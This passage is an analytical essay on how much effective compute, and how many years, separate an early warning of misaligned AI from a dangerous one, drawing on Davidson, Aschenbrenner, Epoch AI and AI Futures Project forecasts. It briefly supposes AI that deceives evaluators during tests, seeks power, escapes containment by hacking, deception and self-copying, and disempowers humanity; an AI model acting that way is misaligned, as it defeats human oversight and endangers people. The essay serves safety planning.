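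Davidson had no direct way to measure the gap, so he combined several weak kinds of evidence. His longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AI that can do everything | An upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of the best AI of the time | A tighter upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between tasks | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
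| Improvement within one field | About 5 | 3 |
| Length of feedback horizons | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain sizes of different animals | About 3 | 2 |
| Brain sizes of different people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The upper limits come from subtraction. The largest training run of the time had used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude below the endpoint. Davidson also judged that even 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would not be enough for 20% of tasks, so the compute needed for 20% is at most nine orders of magnitude below the endpoint.

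For progress within one field, he looked at GPT-2 and GPT-3, which he put about 2.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute apart. He guessed that two more jumps of that size, about five orders of magnitude in total, would take a model from 20% of language tasks to all of them. The board game Go gives a smaller number, though it is only one task. About 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of training compute gave DeepMind's Go program 300 to 700 points. Four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude, would therefore cover that range.

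The differences in compute between tasks come from an extrapolation of how GPT models improved on a set of benchmarks. It implied that the models would master the easiest benchmark with four or five orders of magnitude less compute than the hardest would require. Davidson lowered this gap to three orders of magnitude because newer training methods made better use of compute, then added two because real jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

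The argument from human brains starts with studies suggesting that a person with a 10% larger brain scores about 4.5 IQ points higher. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If a model ten times as large needs ten times as much data, it takes 100 times the compute to train, so the gap is two orders of magnitude. Davidson recognised the argument's weakness, which is that computers are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do. AI may therefore take over its first 20% of tasks very early, which would make the gap wider than two orders of magnitude.

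How companies organize work moves the estimate in the opposite direction. An AI that can turn a plan into a presentation saves little time if someone first has to write the plan in a special format. If companies can't easily hand over parts of jobs, then by the time AI reaches the 20% mark, it will already be able to do most of the remaining work.

The evidence from machines suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude, the evidence from brains suggests two or three, and Davidson's estimate of four is a compromise. He described the gap as very important and very uncertain, and a reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* called it the model's most important parameter. When Davidson varied his assumptions in a simulation, crossing the gap took a median of 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

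### Aschenbrenner's count

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated from past models instead of making comparisons with the brain. He counted the orders of magnitude between those models and assumed that the same number again would bring a similar improvement.

GPT-2 took about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train and GPT-4 between 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a difference of 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude in raw compute. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms added the equivalent of another one to two orders of magnitude. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student, and attributed the improvement to these gains. He expected compute and algorithms each to keep adding about half an order of magnitude a year,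 which would make effective compute about 100,000 times larger by the end of 2027. He argued that another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could well produce AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defined as models able to do the work of an AI researcher.

He did not include in this count a third kind of progress, which he called "unhobbling". Changes of this kind, such as tools, chains of thought and reinforcement learning from human feedback, let a model use abilities it already has.

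The school comparison is the weak part of the argument. A child's progress through school has no known relation to orders of magnitude of compute, and Aschenbrenner had only one earlier jump of this size to extrapolate from. He also warned that developers might run out of internet text.

His forecast of the overall pace of progress has been more accurate than his account of where progress would come from. On his trend, the largest runs would have reached at least 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by early 2026. Yet Anthropic advanced the frontier that year with models that mostly took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gains from 2023 to 2025 came largely from unhobbling, which he had left out of his count. Someone tracking only base models would have thought OpenAI was well behind his schedule.

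### How biological anchors held up

By early 2026, few people still expected transformative AI as late as the 2050s. That February, the blogger Scott Alexander asked in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten) how Cotra could have been right about so much but still forecast a date that looked about twenty years too late.

Cotra and Davidson both assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year. A 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, put the actual growth at 10.7 times. They had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but they had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the data suggested 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, then assumed even slower progress than it found. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

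With growth of 3.6 times a year, it takes about 21 years to cross 11.5 orders of magnitude. With growth of 10.7 times a year, it takes about 11. An error of one order of magnitude in the anchors changes the date by only one or two years. Alexander says that dropping every anchor except the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's model and got a prediction of AGI in 2030.

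*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects this defence, arguing that estimating the compute AGI needs was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have helped to set the answer in advance, so that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable.

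We can't yet say how far off the anchors were, because that depends on when transformative AI arrives. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and growing 10.7 times a year, the largest training run would reach about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP in 2020 terms by 2030. If transformative AI arrived then, Cotra's median would be only about one order of magnitude too high, which would make it a very good guess. If it arrived in 2027, the largest run would be about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below her median, and the LessWrong reply would be right. Both figures depend on uncertain estimates of algorithmic progress.

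Yudkowsky rejected the method because he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such change has happened, since even the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 bent the trend only modestly. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come before 2050, whether through deep learning or through whatever replaced it, and he looks right about that.

Alexander also agrees with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

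### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project also used a required amount of effective compute, but estimated it from trends in what models can do instead of from the brain. Its model, published in December 2025, predicts when a company will have an Automated Coder, which the project defines as AI so useful that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizons as effective compute grows and chose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need.

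The AI Futures Project's model puts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about four orders of magnitude of effective compute. That is as large as Davidson's entire gap, although nobody thinks that GPT-4 could do 20% of all cognitive work and GPT-5 all of it. The units differ, as Davidson counts FLOP with 2020 algorithms and expected algorithms to improve slowly. The AI Futures Project measures efficiency by the compute needed to reach the same level of ability, so gains from post-training can count too. Estimates of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also vary, since growth of 10.7 times a year over the 29 months between their releases would give only 2.5 orders of magnitude.

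*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the idea that training compute is a single number that determines ability as "increasingly fraught". It also lists two serious problems with time horizons: it is unclear which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how the trend will curve.

They now prefer a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simple form, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest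 credible value, it would take 44 months. This method gives a date without requiring a distance in FLOP, though the full model can convert the result back into effective compute.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that time horizons were growing faster than expected. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, who lowered the time horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that reduction alone would bring his date forward by about six months.

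By November, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2027 now looks much more plausible than it did to most of his critics.

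In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their scenario of a rapid takeover of AI research by AI. They later raised this to about 75%. That is a good record for such a detailed forecast, but it covers capabilities and dates, so it is little evidence of how many orders of magnitude of compute lie between a warning and a disaster.

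### Why the gap is not a fixed number

None of these forecasts measures the gap between the warning point and the danger point. Davidson mentioned a version of this gap, between AI that blatantly seeks power and AI that would cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned, but did not estimate its size.

We have no reason to expect those ends to match 20% and 100% of tasks. To escape containment, an AI needs particular skills, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people and running copies of itself, but it doesn't need to be good at tax law or interior design. Davidson's own evidence suggests that the compute needed for different tasks can vary by five orders of magnitude, so AI could acquire the dangerous skills long before it can do everything else. We could then infer very little about the lead time from the wide gap between degrees of automation.

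The warning point also depends on how many tests evaluators run. Suppose a model deceives its evaluators in one test out of 10,000, and this rate rises tenfold with each order of magnitude of training compute. An evaluator who runs 30,000 tests has a 95% chance of catching the first model at least once. One who runs 300 tests has a 3% chance, and would reach 95% only with a model trained on 100 times the compute. If the danger point is three orders of magnitude beyond the first model, the first evaluator would measure a gap of three orders of magnitude between warning and danger, and the second a gap of one.

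Even then, some people will say the model was only playing a role in an artificial test, and will wait for a harmful incident in ordinary use.

The danger point also depends on how many copies of a model can run at once. Davidson distinguishes AI that can *perform* a task from AI that can *automate* it, which also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Training compute is a rough guide to how many chips are available, because a company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run it. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so in the time the training took, the chips could process about three times as many tokens as the model trained on.

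The chips that trained a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens could generate about 100 trillion tokens in the time training took. If that was 90 days and each copy wrote 50 tokens a second, the company could run about 250,000 copies at once. The actual number would be lower, since chips usually work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train one. A company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies of the same model. A few hundred copies might be easy to contain when a few million would not be, even though the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

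Stronger defences move the danger point later, but companies may move it earlier again by giving models more access to their systems.

Developers can also make an existing model more capable without more pretraining. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research reports that better *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, could make models much more useful on very large tasks than they were with the scaffolding most people used. A model could therefore become dangerous months after its training ended, when somebody found a better way to run it. Better reinforcement learning also reduces how much more pretraining compute is needed to reach dangerous AI.

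The size of the gap depends on how much compute AGI needs. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude overall, but only two or three if AGI needs 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, and five or six if it needs 10<sup>38</sup> or more. His overall estimate therefore doesn't suit anyone who now expects AGI much sooner than he did in 2023.

### What a rough range can still rule out

These estimates still have some value. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats such forecasts as small pieces of evidence that reduce near-total uncertainty to partial uncertainty. He complains that many critics of Cotra's forecast went from "this model could be wrong" to "so there is nothing to worry about", when the error turned out to be in the other direction.

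The same defence works for the gap. Much of the movement described above disappears if a forecaster specifies which tests would count as a warning, what defences she assumes and how many copies could run. The remaining uncertainty is about the models, and even a wide range limits it. Suppose the gap is one to eight orders of magnitude, a range borrowed from Davidson. Developers would cross it in one to eight years at growth of 10.7 times a year, or in two to sixteen years at his slower average of about half an order of magnitude a year, so a lead time of thirty years is ruled out at either rate.

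Long lead times are easier to rule out than short ones. If AI that can do all cognitive work could also disempower humanity, as Davidson believes, then the time left after a warning can't be longer than the time until such AI exists. Earlier forecasts for AGI lower that limit. There is no similar minimum, because a warning could come too late to leave any time, however slowly compute grows. At the recent pace, a government that needed five years after a warning to set up inspections and secure the largest data centres would have enough time only if the gap were wider than about five orders of magnitude, which is more than Davidson's best guess.

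## Why the same compute gap can mean different numbers of years

The recent pace combines several trends. Companies spend more on each training run, a dollar buys more computing speed, runs last longer, and researchers learn to get more out of the same compute. Any of these trends can slow while the others continue, so developers might close the same gap in under two years or in more than five.

### Adding up the growth rates

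A run's effective compute is the money spent on its chips, times the computing speed each dollar buys, times the length of the run, times the efficiency of the methods. When quantities multiply, their orders of magnitude add, so

lead time = gap ÷ (s + h + d + a)

Here s is the growth in spending on the chips for one run, h the growth in computing speed per dollar, d the growth in the length of runs and a the growth in algorithmic efficiency, all in orders of magnitude per year.

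The first three terms make up the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts that growth at 5 times a year since 2020, or 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, which accounts for 0.17 of the 0.70. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs get about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for another 0.15. The remaining 0.38 is growth in spending, so each year companies must have spent about 2.4 times as much on the chips for their largest runs as the year before.

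Epoch AI also reports that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. That figure seems to include the cost of the time each run occupies the chips, because 3.5 times 1.49 is already about 5. Using it for s while also including d would therefore count the longer runs twice.

The table below mostly assumes that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year, a round figure between Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7 and a more recent estimate of 3.5. The gap is a factor of 100 in effective compute. No row includes any speedup from AI doing AI research.

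| What happens | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Total, in orders of magnitude | Time to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth continues | 5 times | 3 times | 1.18 | 20 months |
| Training compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 times | 3 times | 0.88 | 27 months |
| Spending and run length stop growing | 1.49 times | 2 times | 0.47 | 51 months |

The last row assumes that algorithmic progress slows along with compute. It also depends on how fast chips improve. If they improved by a factor of 1.3 a year, close to the rate Epoch AI used until recently, the same gap would take nearly five years to close.

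The exact past rate of compute growth matters less than the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for compute growth. The first row becomes 22 months at the low end and 19 at the high end. With Patel and Han's estimate of algorithmic progress, 1.57 times a year, the first row becomes 27 months, and with Epoch AI's best guess of 10 times a year for general ability, it becomes 14.

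Whether the fivefold trend still holds is less clear. The largest training run Epoch AI had identified by spring 2026 was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the trend holds, someone will have trained a model with several times 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by the end of 2026, but leading companies no longer publish the figures that would confirm it.

The growth rate can also change partway across a gap. Suppose compute grows at the first row's rate for one year after the warning, then at the last row's rate.

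| Gap, in orders of magnitude | Past growth continues | Growth slows after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 33 months |
| 4 | 41 months | 83 months |

A slowdown that everyone can see coming may therefore do nothing for a small gap and double the time for a large one.

### One run's share of the world's chips

The second row of the first table uses the growth in chip sales. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Growth appears to have slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant, and buyers may just be waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

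If training runs grow fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's chips doubles every year. How long that can continue depends on how large the share is now. The share is the product of three others: the company's share of the world's compute, the share of the company's compute that goes to research and development, and the share of that which goes to the final run.

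OpenAI's compute use is the easiest to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 had about the computing power of 16 million Nvidia H100s, and OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million, or about 11%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs of released models at 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024.

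Multiplying these figures gives about 0.5% of the world's compute. The estimate is crude, since the figures cover different years and the last is in dollars, not operations. But a share starting at 0.5% and doubling every year would take more than four years to reach 10%. So for now, the world's supply of chips does not force growth in training compute to slow to 2.5 times a year.

Each of the three shares has its own limit. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and these growth rates continue. The two companies would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They would find it hard to keep growing faster than the chip industry long before they reached 100%.

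The research share can fall as well as rise. OpenAI gave more than half of its compute to research in 2024. If that share was 70% and fell to 50% in 2025, research compute grew 2.9 times that year instead of fourfold. Serving customers brings in money for more chips later, but the chips used to serve them aren't training models in the meantime. Newer hardware slightly reduces the competition for chips between research and customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when compute capacity grew 2.6 times, so a company can serve the same agents with a smaller part of its chips.

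The last share, which goes to the final run, could change fastest. Denain and Wu found it was small at two Chinese companies too, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. A company that raised it from 10% to 50% would immediately have five times as much compute for the run (0.70 orders of magnitude more), while its experiments would lose less than half of theirs. If spending has stopped growing, this cuts the time to cross the gap from 51 months to 33.

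A company can do this only once, and it would give up experiments that it presumably values. But if one company commits to a single very large run, a forecaster who assumes that the largest run grows in step with the world's chips could predict a date a year and a half too late. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecast a milder effect, in which companies could keep training compute growing fivefold for one or two more years by giving training a larger share of their compute.

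### Money

Spending contributes more than half of the growth in training compute, so the most obvious limit is financial. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Past that point, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to build more.

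Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, world spending would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, reached a similar conclusion from the price of single training systems. A system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and, on the trend at the time, would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become far more useful by then. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as chips improved, which he put at 1.4 times a year. He expected training compute to grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold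 increase to take until about 2050.

A commenter on Nesov's post calculates the growth from the supply of chips instead of the supply of money. If chips get 1.2 times better each year and factories make 1.3 times as many, compute grows 1.56 times a year even after the boom. The next 2,000-fold increase then takes 17 years instead of 22. Part of the disagreement is about profits. If demand weakened, Nvidia might have to accept much lower margins, and the same money would buy more chips. Nesov replied that even the largest possible price cut would shorten that time by less than three years.

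The leading developers have kept spending so far. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. According to its stock-market filing, Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion in total (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic is committed to this spending even though its customers can leave at any time.

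Such commitments make a financial crisis at an AI company more likely, but they also mean that if demand fell, compute would fall more slowly. Chips under contract would keep arriving, and the company could train models on the chips it no longer needed for customers, for as long as it could pay for them.

If spending on chips stopped growing, total compute would at first still grow faster than chips improve. After several years of 2.5-fold annual growth, the latest year's purchases provide 60% of the compute of all chips ever bought. Another year of equal spending, on chips 1.49 times as good, would multiply the total by 1.9. If nobody retired old chips, the total would then grow about 1.7-fold the next year and 1.6-fold the year after. The third row of the first table therefore describes a world several years after spending levels off.

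### Construction and power

Money takes time to turn into compute, and larger amounts take longer. Epoch AI estimated the delay for each level of investment.

| What a company needs | Investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
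| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year between the decision to build and the finished model. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so a longer delay at one stage postpones all the later ones. Epoch AI calculated that a developer on OpenAI's path in 2025 would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, instead of around 2030.

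OpenAI's spending has grown faster since then, but that may only be because other companies started building data centers for it early enough. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and a developer can get compute much sooner by signing a contract for a half-finished data center than by starting a new one. Some projects also move much faster than the table suggests. xAI built the first part of its Colossus data center, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days.

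Electricity is part of the delay. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, and the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Shortages also raise prices. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, which cancels much of a year's hardware improvement for companies that rent.

A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's latest figures. If developers can close a compute gap in less than two years, they will mostly use data centers that were already under construction when the warning came. A shortage of power or money that began after the warning would come too late to delay them much.

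### Clusters, chip generations and steps

Data centers and new chips arrive in large units, so training compute doesn't grow as smoothly as a yearly rate suggests. In *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates how much pretraining compute the best-equipped company could use for each year's largest model, assuming that every run lasts three months and achieves 40% of the chips' maximum speed.

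| Year of the model | Example of hardware | Pretraining compute | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,000–25,000 A100 chips | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | – |
| 2024 | 32,000 H100 chips | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 9.5 times |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100 chips | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 3 times |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100 chips | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 2.2 times |
| 2027 | 1 gigawatt of Blackwell chips | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 4.6 times |
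| 2028 | 3 gigawatts of Blackwell chips | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 3.3 times |
| 2029 | 5 gigawatts of Rubin chips | 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 4 times |
| 2030 | 7 gigawatts of Rubin chips | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP | 1.3 times |
| 2031 | 11 gigawatts of Feynman chips | 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP | 2.2 times |

Training compute increases by an average of 3.2 times a year, or 0.50 orders of magnitude, but single years range from 1.3 to 9.5 times. The jump in 2024 needed only about 1.4 times as many chips because each was nearly seven times as fast. Part of that speedup comes from Nesov's assumption that developers switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the count of operations. He expects no new generation of training chips in 2030, only more chips of the old one.

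The series shows what the hardware would allow, and developers may use less. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used the amount given for 2026, and it may have. But if Sam McCandlish's statement is right, most of Anthropic's models that year used less than a tenth of that amount. The later rows depend on guesses about chips that nobody has made yet.

The steps matter most for small gaps. Suppose the danger point takes half an order of magnitude more compute than the warning point, and algorithms don't improve. At the average rate, developers would close that gap in one year. If the warning comes from the 2028 model, the 2029 model passes the danger point. If it comes from the 2029 model, even the 2031 model falls slightly short, so the same gap lasts more than two years.

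The lead time can also be much shorter than a year. Evaluators may need eight months to find clear evidence of misalignment in the 2028 model. By then, the 2029 model is four months away, and its training run has probably begun. Nobody trains a model of intermediate size that could give a second warning, so the lead time is the same whether the danger point lies at 1.5 times the 2028 model's compute or at 3.9 times. Better algorithms and post-training produce some intermediate gains in capability between large training runs, but a company that saves its improvements for the next large run will release them all together.

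Epoch AI expects a step of this kind in late 2027. From August 2024 to mid-2026, the record for the most computing power in one data center grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The record holder in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects nothing much larger until October 2027, when Google's Goodnight site should reach 2 million. QTS Cedar Rapids should reach 3.5 million in November. If both are on time, the record will more than double in about six weeks after more than a year with little change. At the average rate, an increase of that size would take over eight months. However, a company can use part of a data center for a training run or link several together, so the largest data center may not match the largest training cluster.

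The hardware that runs finished models also causes steps. To write a token, chips must read the model's parameters from memory, which is fast only if the model fits into one or two groups of closely connected chips. Nesov calculates that the best model for 2024's training compute would have had about 4.2 trillion parameters, while servers then could run at most about 1.3 trillion at a useful speed. Companies therefore had to train smaller models than their compute allowed or accept slow and expensive ones. Nvidia's next systems raised the limit to 27 trillion parameters, so developers could use two years of growth in training compute at once.

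A slow model could still be dangerous. A developer could train a model that is too expensive to sell and use it internally, so AI may become dangerous before the hardware for a public release is available.

The same increase in compute may also improve models less than it used to, because text is running out. Nesov assumes that developers have 200 trillion tokens of unique data. The 2028 model would ideally train on 900 trillion, so it would have to train on repeated data. From 2026 to 2028, compute grows 15-fold. He expects the benefit to double to 30-fold because mixture-of-experts models will use a smaller fraction of their parameters on each token. He then expects the lack of data to reduce it to perhaps 20-fold. From 2028 to 2031, compute grows only 11-fold, and the data shortage is more than three times as severe.

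### Slower experiments, slower algorithms

The first table treats compute and algorithms as separate, apart from a guess in the last row. They are probably connected, because researchers test new methods by training models. OpenAI calls compute a gating factor for its research, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this connection with an equation from the economics of innovation:

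dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute for experiments. A larger λ means that experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. Growth is steady only when the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, and then

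growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithms also improve half as fast in the long run. This makes the slowdowns in the first table much more severe. If algorithms improve threefold a year when all compute grows fivefold, they improve only 1.9 times a year when it grows 2.5 times. The gap of two orders of magnitude then takes 36 months to close, instead of the 27 it would take if algorithms still improved threefold a year. With flat spending, algorithms improve 1.3 times a year, and the gap takes almost seven years to close.

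Whitfill and colleagues used the model to forecast METR's time horizons from OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028. In their forecast, the slowdown moves the arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed more because developers reach them later, after a longer period of slow growth.

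In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, time horizons rose with training compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, over about four orders of magnitude. That makes it reasonable to convert compute into time horizons, although the line flattened somewhat at the top. It doesn't show that algorithmic progress slows when experiments do, because compute grew steadily throughout the period studied and the data include no slowdown.

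The long-run formula also leaves out the period in which algorithmic progress slows. If spending levelled off and λ were 1, the equation implies that algorithmic progress would take about a year to fall to half its old pace, and developers would cross the gap in five and a half years instead of almost seven. Another commenter on Nesov's 2025 post guesses that this slowdown would take two or three years even if companies stopped adding compute and staff, because researchers would learn to use what they had better. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year for two and a half years and then improved at half that rate, developers would cross the gap in about three years and five months.

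Algorithmic progress could slow even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted, because some algorithmic gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. This effect and a shortage of experiments could slow progress at the same time, but neither would help much if the gap were small, because developers might cross it before progress had slowed noticeably.

All of this assumes that compute limits research more than the supply of researchers does. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop applying if AI could do enough of the research to make up for the missing compute.

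## How AI research by AI shortens a compute gap

AI already does part of that research, and each better model can help developers build the next one sooner. The speed along the effective-compute scale then depends on how far developers have already come, so they may cross the last order of magnitude before the danger point faster than the first one after the warning. In its simplest form,

dx/dt = c + a × s(x)

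Here x is the position on the scale in orders of magnitude, c is the yearly growth in training compute, and a is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that researchers would achieve without AI. The factor s(x) is how much AI at position x speeds up their work on algorithms.

With training compute growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, developers would need 27 months to close the earlier gap of two orders of magnitude. If AI tripled the rate of algorithmic progress on the logarithmic scale, efficiency would grow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27-fold a year, and they would need 13 months. The middle row below assumes that AI's help grows as the gap closes.

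| Speed-up of algorithmic progress, s | First order of magnitude | Second | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 13.7 months | 13.7 months | 27 months |
| Starts at 1 and doubles with each order of magnitude | 11.2 months | 6.9 months | 18 months |
| Always 3 | 6.6 months | 6.6 months | 13 months |

In the middle case, a forecaster who extrapolated from the speed of progress on the day of the warning would overestimate the remaining time by nine months.

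### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Whether s keeps rising depends on a contest between two effects. Better software gives developers more research effort, but it also means that they have already found the easier improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the same equation for algorithmic progress as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast, with total research effort, R, in place of compute for experiments:

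dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × R<sup>λ</sup>

A is again algorithmic efficiency, β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra effort helps. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as developers can hire staff and buy chips. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

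growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>λ−β</sup>.

The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI researchers keep getting better.

The table sets λ to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes eight months, close to the pace of threefold yearly progress.

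| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | First factor of 10 | Second factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 6 years | 60 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 27 months | 27 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 5.7 months | 4 months | 19 months | 6 months |

With r at 0.5, total effort must quadruple for each doubling of efficiency, but the developer's monthly effort only doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With r at 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 27 months. Real software must reach some limit first, so a forecast needs an estimate of that limit as well as of r.

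### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

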